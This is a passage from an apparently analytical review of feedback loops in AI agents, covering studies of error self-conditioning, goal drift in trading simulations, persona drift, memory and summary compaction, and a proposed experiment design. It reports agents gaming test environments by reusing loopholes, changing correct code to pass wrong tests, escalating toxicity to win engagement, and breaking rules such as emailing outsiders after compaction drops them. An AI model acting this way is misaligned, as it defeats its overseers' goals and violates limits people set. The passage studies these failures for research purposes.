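In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could deliberately push another toward more extreme beliefs. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, play 3,309 personas based on respondents to a US social survey. A second agent identified a belief that mattered to the persona and tried to make it more extreme over 30 turns of conversation. In a comparison condition, it did the same with a belief the persona considered unimportant. Each condition had a control in which the second agent discussed the belief neutrally.

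Every five turns, the researchers asked about the belief's importance, feelings toward its supporters and opponents, and willingness to spend money and time on it, join a violent protest or go to war. All of these measures rose relative to the controls, and rose more for beliefs the persona already held. Related beliefs also became more extreme. The main results held for another small model, Qwen3-8B, too. Seckin and colleagues accounted for chance better than Geng and colleagues because they had neutral controls and asked the initial questions nine times to check that answers were reasonably consistent.

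It is less clear that holding a belief made the difference. The unimportant beliefs came from a list of trivial preferences, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches", which people are unlikely to fight over. A better comparison would have used serious beliefs that the persona didn't hold.

Some of the rise may also be imitation. The researchers told the second agent to act as someone who would spend $10,000 a month and 80 hours a week on the belief, while the neutral agent's figures were both zero. The persona then answered questions about these same quantities. Imitation can't explain the whole rise, since the instructions didn't mention protest or war. But the model was playing a character and its answers had no consequences for it, so they don't show what an agent with a real budget and a task to finish would do.

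This wasn't a self-made loop either, because an agent was instructed to apply the pressure, and its instructions kept its position at the extreme throughout. Most measures of beliefs the persona already held rose sharply at first, then levelled off or fell. A constant push would produce a similar levelling-off in the opinion equation if the loop gain were below 1, but several of the answer scales had an upper limit, which would have the same effect.

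## How agents respond to their own earlier outputs

In a long run, much of an agent's context consists of its own earlier messages, guesses and tool calls. If these make the agent more likely to repeat what it did before, a feedback loop can form even without a search engine.

### Why a model continues its own patterns

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. If the first 20 sums in a document are wrong, the 21st probably is too, so a model that predicts well may continue with a wrong answer even when it could work out the right one. The same tendency is useful when a user puts three good worked examples in a prompt and the model treats the fourth case the same way, which researchers call in-context learning. Later training, which rewards good replies and completed tasks, can weaken this tendency but doesn't necessarily remove it.

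An agent's record could affect it in four ways. The agent could repeat its errors, pursue a different goal from the one it was given, answer in a different manner, or change its stated beliefs. The last three are forms of drift, meaning an unrequested change during a run. Any of the four can occur without the others. For example, an agent may become chatty but still do its job, or keep miscalculating while pursuing the right goal.

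### Errors that follow errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that requires almost no reasoning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

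That result could occur without a feedback loop. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, regardless of its earlier answers, will get 15 in a row right only 46% of the time. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately, counting an answer as right if the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

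Length could explain the fall in accuracy, since models often do worse with more text in the context. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that were wrong at a rate they chose, then measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which is the effect of length. It fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

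Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors, but their accuracy dropped as the error rate in the history rose. This fits the explanation based on prediction, because a larger model is better at recognizing what kind of text it is continuing.

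Writing out intermediate steps before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 thinking models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training that rewards success may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the preceding text, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context and their new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers. Ordinary models told to reason step by step still did worse after errors, but their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so that result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

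A model doing the adding task needs only the last total and can ignore the rest of its record, but an agent investigating a slow website has to rely on what it found an hour ago, including any mistakes in it.

These experiments also measure only one pass through the loop, because the researchers fixed the history instead of letting errors build up. In a full loop, a model can condition on its own errors and still settle at a tolerable error rate. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in its history adds g points to that rate. If its own answers become its history, its error rate settles at 1% / (1 − g), which is 2% if g is 0.5 and 10% if g is 0.9. The rate climbs until most answers are wrong only if g is close to 1 or above it.

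Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures that another team had released in 2025, drawn from three agent benchmarks, and judged that about 48% of those on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, a shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a failing action because it has no better idea, which would happen even if its earlier outputs had no influence on it.

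### Goals that slip

Most later work on goals builds on a stock-trading simulation by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. The agent manages a fund's portfolio, quarter by quarter, with standing instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives emails and news articles that favor the other goal but contain no order to switch. The drift score compares each run with one that has no such pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its assigned goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

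When the instructions stated that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal". The pressure to drift comes mostly from outside the agent, but the simulation includes one feedback loop, in which an agent that has strayed starts to receive articles praising the fund's new direction.

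Another version of the test depends more on the agent's own record. As a step toward its goal of cutting emissions, the agent has to pursue profit until the fund reaches a set size, then switch back to that goal. Most models did worse the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64, when its record exceeded 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, went back to buying low-emission stocks but often failed to sell its other stocks.

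To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain it. When they replaced the agent's past messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. They conclude that agents match the patterns in their records, though they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant.

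The random strings are also a strange substitute for a goal. An agent that copies them can't call its tools, so it invests nothing and gets the maximum drift score. This shows that a record of random strings can stop an agent from working, but not that a record of pursuing profit makes it adopt profit as a goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with newer models. Under 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift, but GPT-4o mini still drifted.

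The researchers then had the newer models take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude generally recognized the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a harder version, where the record also contained a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

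In that version, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Each new agent inherits the previous agent's portfolio as well as its messages. Since the score counts the whole portfolio, a model that ignored the messages but kept the inherited stocks would still appear to have drifted. Results from at least one model support this reading. GPT-5-mini recovered fully when told explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held, but struggled without that sentence.

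To test models on their own records, Menon and colleagues had each one pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited its original instructions to say that the goal was cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to cutting emissions, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. These two may have failed to detect the edit, since no new message announced it, or they may have given more weight to their earlier actions.

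In terms of the opinion equation, those two models have strong carry-over. This can help, because the habit that keeps an agent on an outdated goal would also keep it on the right goal if someone tried to talk it into another. Whether an agent's record stabilizes it or leads it astray depends on what the record contains.

In a simulated emergency room, where agents sorted a queue of patients, models recovered from an inherited record much more easily than when they ran a portfolio. Only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after taking over under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity. Each emergency-room result comes from only five runs.

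### A more personal manner

A coding assistant may deny having a favourite programming language in a fresh chat but say it loves Python after hours of debugging. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change using 57 long working sessions donated by users of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

The researchers copied a session at a given point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The table gives results for some of the 23 models they tested at 12 points in a single Claude Code session of 9,643 agent steps.

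| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models, and neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted its size. The last three models in the table did not drift. Llama 3.3 70B and Command R7B answered like assistants throughout. Claude Opus 4.1 scored below 1 even after filler, so it was already answering in a personal way and had little room to drift.

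Ding and colleagues point out that Claude had written the session, so the models from other developers were continuing a transcript they had not produced. Nobody has tested any of the 23 models on a long session of its own. The results show that a model takes on the manner of the text in its context, which is one part of a feedback loop, but they do not show that the model would have produced such text itself.

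Other results make a growing feedback loop unlikely here. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's drift was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly after that. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had a similar effect, so the model seems to be reacting to agent transcripts in general rather than to its own accumulated choices. Replacing part of the record with a summary made almost no difference.

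The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which model scores the answers. The main judge's scores gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but scores from judges in five model families differed even on the gap's direction. Their rankings of which models drift more were more consistent. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added some of the newest models. Claude Opus 5 drifted most, with a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 barely drifted and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. The experiments on errors and goals include no models this recent.

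A model's manner can change without its work getting worse. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models in the panel followed that instruction less often after the real session than after filler. But a relevant session helped models choose the next tool call in a task, because it contained the file names and error messages they needed.

### Whether an agent talks itself into a belief

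There is less direct evidence about beliefs. In the debates that Geng and colleagues ran, a model's context included both its own arguments and its opponent's when it answered again, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work on hallucinations that "snowball", in which one invented fact leads to others that support it.

A better test would have a model write reasons for a randomly assigned answer, then ask it the question again later. A second copy of the model would read the same reasons under someone else's name and answer the same question. If the first copy changed its answer more often, authorship would make the reasons more persuasive. If both changed equally often, an agent's own notes would be no more persuasive than the same text from someone else, although the agent would still reread its own notes more often.

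### Divergence that levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common assumption that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while new requests pushed them to be more conversational. In another, models played customers with a set goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, the researchers used a standard measure of how far the model's next-word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's.

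This divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. To describe its course, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts each turn's change from the current level. Rearranged, the line is:

D(t+1) = m + g·D(t)

D is the divergence, m is a constant and g corresponds to the loop gain. In runs without reminders of the rules, g is 0.04 for GPT-4.1, −0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three are far below 1, so on this evidence a model that strays at one turn is no more likely to stray at the next.

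Dongre and colleagues interpret these numbers as a sign of a restoring force, but pure chance would produce the same pattern. When someone rolls a die repeatedly, a lower number usually follows a six even though each roll is independent of the last, and a line fitted to the rolls has a g of about 0. Noise in the measurements also pushes the estimate of g toward 0, so large swings from turn to turn could mask a slow drift. The results are good evidence that divergence didn't build up over eight or ten turns in these models, but weak evidence that something was correcting it.

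Using GPT-4.1 as the standard can also hide changes in the model under test, because GPT-4.1 was given the same conversation, along with the original goal. If a long exchange made both models more informal, the distance between them might not change.

Levelling off is also compatible with the other findings. A loop with a gain below 1 can settle well away from where it started, as in the worked example with errors. Drift in manner likewise appeared early and then stayed roughly level. Dongre and colleagues cast doubt on runaway growth, at least over short conversations with small models.

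### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Agents usually have a task and receive tool results from outside. In 2025, Anthropic tested a setup with almost neither by connecting two copies of Claude Opus 4 and letting them talk. According to the magazine Nautilus, the prompts were as open as "You have complete freedom", and in 90 to 100% of the conversations the two copies soon turned to consciousness and self-awareness. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who ran the experiments says the conversations usually moved from philosophy to "spirals of gratitude", and then to something like spiritual bliss.

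Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that training gave Claude a slight leaning toward spiritual subjects, which accumulates when two copies talk because each one's output becomes the other's input. Both copies have the same leaning, so neither pulls the other back. The leaning can build up even with a gain below 1. If each reply keeps 95% of the drift so far and adds the same small nudge, the total drift approaches 20 times the size of that nudge.

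The account in Asterisk only partly fits this. The conversations reached consciousness "almost immediately", so Claude's initial leaning toward the topic can't have been very slight in this setting. Accumulation better explains the later stages, when gratitude gave way to bliss. Anthropic reports that when Claude could end a conversation with itself, it did so at turn 7 on average, so the most extreme endings may depend partly on the copies having to continue.

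Conversations between copies of later models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.1 and disappeared starting with the 4.5 models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 66% of conversations dwindled to single emojis, as did 57% with Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Mythos Preview, 55% became a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop.

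Training therefore changed where these conversations end, but many still collapse into repetition, as a tendency to continue patterns would produce when nothing interrupts it. These conversations are a poor guide to how a coding agent will behave, because its next test result may contradict its earlier output. They are more relevant to agents that mostly exchange messages with copies of themselves.

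### When outputs come back through the world

An agent's outputs can also affect the world in ways that change what it reads next. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a social media account and get as much engagement as possible. It writes a post, sees how people respond and uses their responses to write the next one. If angry posts get more replies, its posts may become angrier each time, even though nobody asked for anger and no training has taken place.

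This is a form of in-context reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measure of success within a single run, but in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Pan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives escalating toxicity on social media as an example. The agent is in the same position as a recommender that learns from clicks.

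More outside information won't necessarily correct this loop. The replies are real evidence that anger attracts engagement, but they can't act as outside correction because they depend on what the agent posted and measure the wrong thing.

Feedback can also be wrong simply because the test that produced it is incorrect. *COBALT* (2026) describes coding tasks that include some incorrect tests. The models can edit only their own programs, not the tests, so they should keep a correct program when it fails an incorrect test. Even the latest models at the time often changed correct programs to satisfy the tests. They would have done better to trust their earlier output, so teaching agents to discount their own records has a drawback.

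Agents that find a way to cheat tend to keep using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played series of text games that contained a loophole, with the record of earlier games in their context. Over 20 runs each, they often won and lost several games before discovering the loophole, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used it in this set-up.

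The paper calls hacking "addictive", but any player who finds a winning move will probably repeat it. The agents may have been continuing a pattern, or they may have learned that the trick worked. Researchers could test which by closing the loophole partway through and counting how many more times the agents try the trick.

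## How memory carries errors and leanings between sessions

Unless the model is retrained, an error or leaning can pass from one session to the next only through something the agent left behind, such as altered files or saved notes. Developers call a store of such notes the agent's memory, and it is the main way errors and leanings carry over.

### From writing a note to acting on it

An agent's memory typically works in a cycle. When the agent finishes a task, it writes a record, which may contain every step it took or only a lesson. Software stores the record with earlier ones, sometimes merging or deleting entries. When a new task arrives, the software converts its description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored tasks with the most similar numbers and adds their records to the agent's context. The agent does the new task with these records available, then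 writes a new record.

A leaning can enter at each step. The agent chooses what to write, and often decides for itself whether the task succeeded. Merging notes can preserve a conclusion but lose the doubts attached to it. Searching by similarity finds notes on the same subject whether or not they are true, and *KEEPER* (2026) cites research showing that such searches can overlook contradictions. The agent may then copy an old solution instead of working out a new one.

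Suppose the agent that blamed the database for a slow website raises the database's connection limit, then restarts the server to apply the change. The site speeds up, but only because the restart freed memory that another program had leaked. The agent writes "Slow site: raised the connection limit. Solved." Two weeks later, the leak has slowed the site again. The new task closely resembles the old one, so the software retrieves the note. The agent raises the limit again, restarts the server, sees the site speed up and saves a second note saying the fix worked. If the software retrieves three notes at a time, by the fourth slowdown all three will list the same useless change as the fix.

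The agent checked the real site every time, but the check couldn't reveal the mistake because the limit change and the restart always happened together. Deleting the original note at this point would leave two other notes that contain the same mistake.

*MemTrace* (2026) sorts memory failures by stage. A system can fail to record information, lose it in an update, delete it, fail to retrieve it, or retrieve it and still answer wrongly. The note about the connection limit doesn't fit any of these well, because the memory worked as designed.

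### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path over the next few seconds (2,000 tasks) and one identified attacks in network traffic (1,200 tasks). Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. The agents began with 100 or 180 records in memory, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more.

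| Rule for saving new records | Hospital questions answered correctly | Successful driving plans | Attacks identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Save what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Save what passes a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital and driving agents did worse when they saved every new record than when they saved none. Saving only the records a language model approved helped the hospital agent a great deal, even though this approval was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The driving agent still did worse with model-approved records than with no new records.

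Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this *experience following*. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers.

A better test on the driving agent retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's own paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the records had been doing harm. The performance gap between the real memory and the corrected one also widened over time under the two looser rules, but closed under the strictest. A feedback loop would widen the gap, but so would the growing share of the agent's own records, which gradually outnumbered the 180 correct ones the memory began with. That change would have widened the gap for a while even if each error had affected only the tasks that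 retrieved it.

When the researchers judged results against the right answers, deleting records that had led to poor results raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the same policy cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, so deletion corrects a memory only if the judge can detect errors.

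### Whether a deleted rule can come back

Many agents save general rules as well as records of what they did. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call *error reproduction*, in which a wrong rule could return after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule, and its records show this. When it later draws lessons from those records, it may infer the same rule again.

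One study compared agents that discarded the guidance they wrote for each task with agents that kept it for later tasks. Discarding worked better in all four comparisons. On household chores in a text game, agents running on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when they discarded the guidance and 26.7% when they kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

This shows that stored guidance can do harm, but not that errors lead to new errors. To look for this, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule back to the older rules that were in context when the agent produced the records the new rule was based on. In most of the six settings, new rules traced to a poorly performing rule were more likely to perform poorly themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a difficult type of task could make both the old and new rules look bad, and the researchers acknowledge that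 their audit can't establish a cause. They didn't plant a wrong rule, delete it and check whether it returned.

In a smaller test, incorrect rules did little direct harm. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks and succeeded on 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect rules. The drop from 23% to 20% is a difference of about one task.

### How long a planted error lasts

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted false statements in conversations with two small models with memory. Another language model played the user. At turn 3 of 15, they inserted either a wrong reply or a matching correct one, then compared the next 12 turns. At first, the wrong reply made the error 58 percentage points more common in one model's answers and 64 points more common in the other's. By the last turn, the differences had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. Direct questions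 about the planted statement could still bring out the error after it had mostly vanished from ordinary replies.

In the opinion equation, this fading corresponds to a loop gain below 1. The error faded when the system rewrote its memory after every turn, but persisted in memory when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry. An agent that keeps old records intact may therefore retain errors longer than one that continually rewrites them.

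The researchers also tried to repair one of the models three turns after the error by restoring the conversation, the memory, or both to what they would have been had the error not occurred. Restoring the conversation removed 28% of the remaining effect, restoring the memory removed 70%, and restoring both removed 98%.

Models may not find such errors themselves. In the *MemDoctor* (2026) experiments, 80% of planted distortions were still in memory at the end of the dialogue, and the model cited the distorted record in 97% of the resulting wrong answers. When the model reviewed these answers without being told they were wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of them. When it was told, it mostly attributed the failure to the answering step, because the record appeared to support the answer.

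### What summaries leave out

Compaction also carries information forward, usually within one long piece of work. Common methods fold the old summary into the new one, so after several rounds the agent is working from a summary of summaries, as *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out. A mistake in the first summary can carry over into every later one. The paper's method summarizes only the latest stretch of work, but some older knowledge still gets through because it shaped what the agent did in that stretch, and errors could presumably get through the same way.

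Summaries also lose instructions. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) tested 20 real sets of instructions that developers had written for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compacted them to half their length, using the compaction prompt from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds, 10% did. "Safety rules" here include any firm limit on the agent's behaviour, such as never changing a live database's structure without a migration file. Step-by-step procedures survived the first round more often, at 83%.

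The exact survival rate is uncertain, partly because Zerhoudi and colleagues cut every summary to its length limit before scoring it, which may have removed some rules. Elsewhere in the paper, they put survival after one round at 19 to 42% across four model families. The automatic scoring was also lenient. Human reviewers judged that 28% of the rules it counted as preserved had become weaker, mostly in the shortest summaries, where a qualifier had often disappeared. Losing a "probably" could likewise make an agent's guess look like a fact, but the study didn't test guesses.

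Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do after such a loss. Each agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of other work and then a request it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, they broke one in 30% of runs. To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen tested one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary.

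Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points but violations of general safety norms by only 6, because models often refuse to leak private data or destroy a live database even without a rule against it. The increase also depended on where the rule was. Violations didn't rise if it was in the system message, the standing instructions that many frameworks preserve. They rose by 50 points if the rule came from the user, 45 if it was a memory entry and 33 if it came from a tool.

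Chen deliberately set tight limits on summary length. Agents broke the rule in 28% of runs when the limit was 15 words and in 7% when it was 300. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

Agents that were never given a rule against an action took that action in 47% of runs, so a single compaction mostly moved agents back toward their default behaviour rather than amplifying a lean. In the opinion equation, this lowers *a*, the pull of the original instructions, and leaves the agent more exposed to everything else in its context. But four rounds of compaction raised violations to 78%, well above the 47% baseline. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task seem normal while leaving out the rule against it.

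Summaries lose some things faster than others. In Ding and colleagues' study of coding sessions, replacing part of the record with a summary barely affected the agent's more personal manner. Summarizing may therefore remove a rule but leave the drift that the rule might have limited, although nobody has tested both in the same run.

### Memory as a follow list

On X, people who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, and they could keep seeing posts from those accounts once the algorithm was off. An agent's notes can likewise preserve the influence of a slanted search tool after someone replaces the tool.

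A follow list affects the whole feed, whereas an agent's saved note matters only when a new task is similar enough for the agent to retrieve it. Followed accounts also keep producing posts without any help from the user, but a note's influence grows only when the agent acts on it and saves another note.

An agent's memory is also easier to inspect and undo than a person's, because researchers can read, copy and delete its notes. People can unfollow accounts, but nobody can delete the beliefs they formed while reading those accounts.

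Still, a partial clean-up may not be enough. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, repairing only the memory left 30% of the effect. Inspection can also miss errors. The note about the connection limit looks like a record of a successful repair, and a reviewer would have to test the change without the restart to discover that it did nothing.

### Following one agent for months

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports results from 847 simulated workflows, in which even the labels for correct answers were synthetic. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, people have to intervene about three times as often, and drift speeds up as interactions accumulate. The paper reports no measurements from deployed agents, although its limitations section could mislead readers by mentioning data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months. The accelerating drift is a property of the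 simulation, so it isn't evidence that real agents have a loop gain above 1.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) documents one agent, Claude Code, which Helwig used on a single software project for eight months. Helwig monitored the agent's memory system closely for the last two months. The memory software ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with all but one of the failures in the first three weeks. These numbers measure whether the software worked, but not whether the agent's conclusions or habits changed.

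At the end of each session, the software proposed decisions and dead ends worth remembering. The agent usually reviewed these proposals, and Helwig checked its reviews in batches. Only 106 of 340 proposals passed, so an agent that saved everything would have kept more than three times as many. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three sessions in a row, although the component's design documents were in the context each time. Agents can therefore ignore what they retrieve as well as follow it too closely.

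The record covers one project with no comparison group, and the agent helped run its own memory system and report on it. The closest comparison Helwig found is a one-month qualitative study of 391 consecutive sessions on another project, which didn't monitor the memory system. Both studies followed an agent for weeks or months, but neither measured whether its leanings grew or faded.

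## Testing for a loop in a running agent, and weakening it

Following one agent for eight months, as Helwig did, can't show what the same agent would have done without the feedback. Researchers who study recommenders face the same problem with viewers, and they can solve it only approximately with counterfactual bots. An agent is much easier to duplicate than a viewer, because between steps its state consists of its context, notes and files, which a researcher can copy.

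### Copying an agent mid-task

Take the agent that suspects the database of slowing down a website. An hour into the job, a researcher saves its state and continues the task in three ways:

- A *self-directed* copy carries on as before, writing its own queries and picking its own pages.
- An *independently supplied* copy keeps its notes and context but reads pages that someone chose without regard to its guess.
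- A *restarted* copy gets the same task and the same website, but no notes or earlier context.

After a few hundred more steps, the researcher asks every copy the same questions, such as how likely the database is to be at fault. The researcher also gives every copy the same short tasks with known answers, such as diagnosing a second slow site.

If the copies that choose their own reading end up more convinced than the copies whose reading is supplied independently, their choices caused the difference. If both stay convinced but the restarted copies don't, the agent's record is probably preserving the belief, and better reading may not be enough to change it.

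It would be fairer to take the independent pages from those another agent chose for the same task after starting from a different guess than to pick them at random. Random pages would mostly be irrelevant, and a copy might do badly for that reason alone.

This comparison shows how much selection matters, but it doesn't measure the loop gain. To measure the gain, the researcher could add a note favouring the database to half of the self-directed copies and track how far their confidence differs from that of the rest. If the gap is 10 points after one round of searching, 8 after the next and 6.4 after that, the gain is 0.8 and the note's effect is fading. If the gap grows from 10 to 12 to 14.4, the gain is 1.2.

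The coding-session study by Ding and colleagues already uses part of this design. But their copies stopped after answering a question, so the experiment didn't test whether a changed answer would lead to changed choices later. Asking questions is cheap (one experiment with 1,440 answers cost $50.65), but letting thousands of copies work for hours would cost far more.

Copying the agent's files also doesn't copy the outside world it acts on. Live websites change between runs, and two copies of the agent can't both email the same customer, so the test needs a simulated or frozen environment.

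### How many runs the test needs

Identical copies will diverge by chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose 20% of the independently supplied copies change a setting without testing the result, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 25% among the self-directed copies. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm (a group of copies treated the same way) is:

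n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.20 and 0.25, n is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 runs per arm. Three arms need about 3,270 runs in total. If the researcher compares the self-directed copies with both other groups and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each arm needs about 1,320 runs.

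| Rise to detect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | About 1,090 |
| 20% to 30% | About 290 |
| 20% to 40% | About 80 |
| 20% to 60% | About 20 |

Experiments on goal drift have been much smaller. Arike and colleagues ran each condition of their trading simulation 20 times, while Menon and colleagues used 10 runs for trading and five for the emergency room. Both teams mostly scored drift on a continuous scale, which can require fewer runs than a yes-or-no outcome, and some of their effects were very large. But small samples are poor evidence that a problem is absent. A model that drifts in one run out of ten would still complete 10 runs without drifting about 35% of the time.

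The runs should also start from states saved across many tasks, with copies of each state assigned to every arm. Running a thousand copies from one moment in one task could give a very precise answer for that moment but little information about any other.

### Onset, rare runs and filler

A test on X that only switched the algorithm off would have missed the effect of switching it on. Copying an agent an hour into its work has the same weakness, because the loop may already have had most of its effect by then. In the sessions that Ding and colleagues copied, some models' manner changed almost immediately and others' changed after tens of steps.

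The researcher should therefore also run the comparison with some copies choosing their own reading from the start and others never doing so. Some copies in the first group can later switch to independent pages. If the two groups differ but the switch changes nothing, the loop has had an effect that continues after the loop is broken.

The researcher should report the worst runs as well as the average, because an average can hide the runs that matter most, just as it would have hidden the few heavy viewers of extremist channels on YouTube. If a similar share of an agent's runs, 0.6%, went badly wrong, 1,090 runs would include six or seven bad ones, but a set of 10 would include none 94% of the time.

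Researchers can reduce the computing time needed to study such runs by copying them, which is impossible with YouTube viewers. At intervals, they can take the tenth of runs that have strayed furthest, continue ten copies of each, and count each copy as a tenth of the original run. This concentrates computing time on the runs that might become extreme without exaggerating how common they are.

The restarted copies have much less text in their context than the others, and they might do better for that reason alone, since length by itself lowered accuracy somewhat in the adding task. To check this, the researcher needs a fourth group whose record is filler of equal length. The filler shouldn't look like the agent's own past messages, or the agent may copy it, as could happen with the random strings that Arike and colleagues used.

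### Nudging YouTube toward the news

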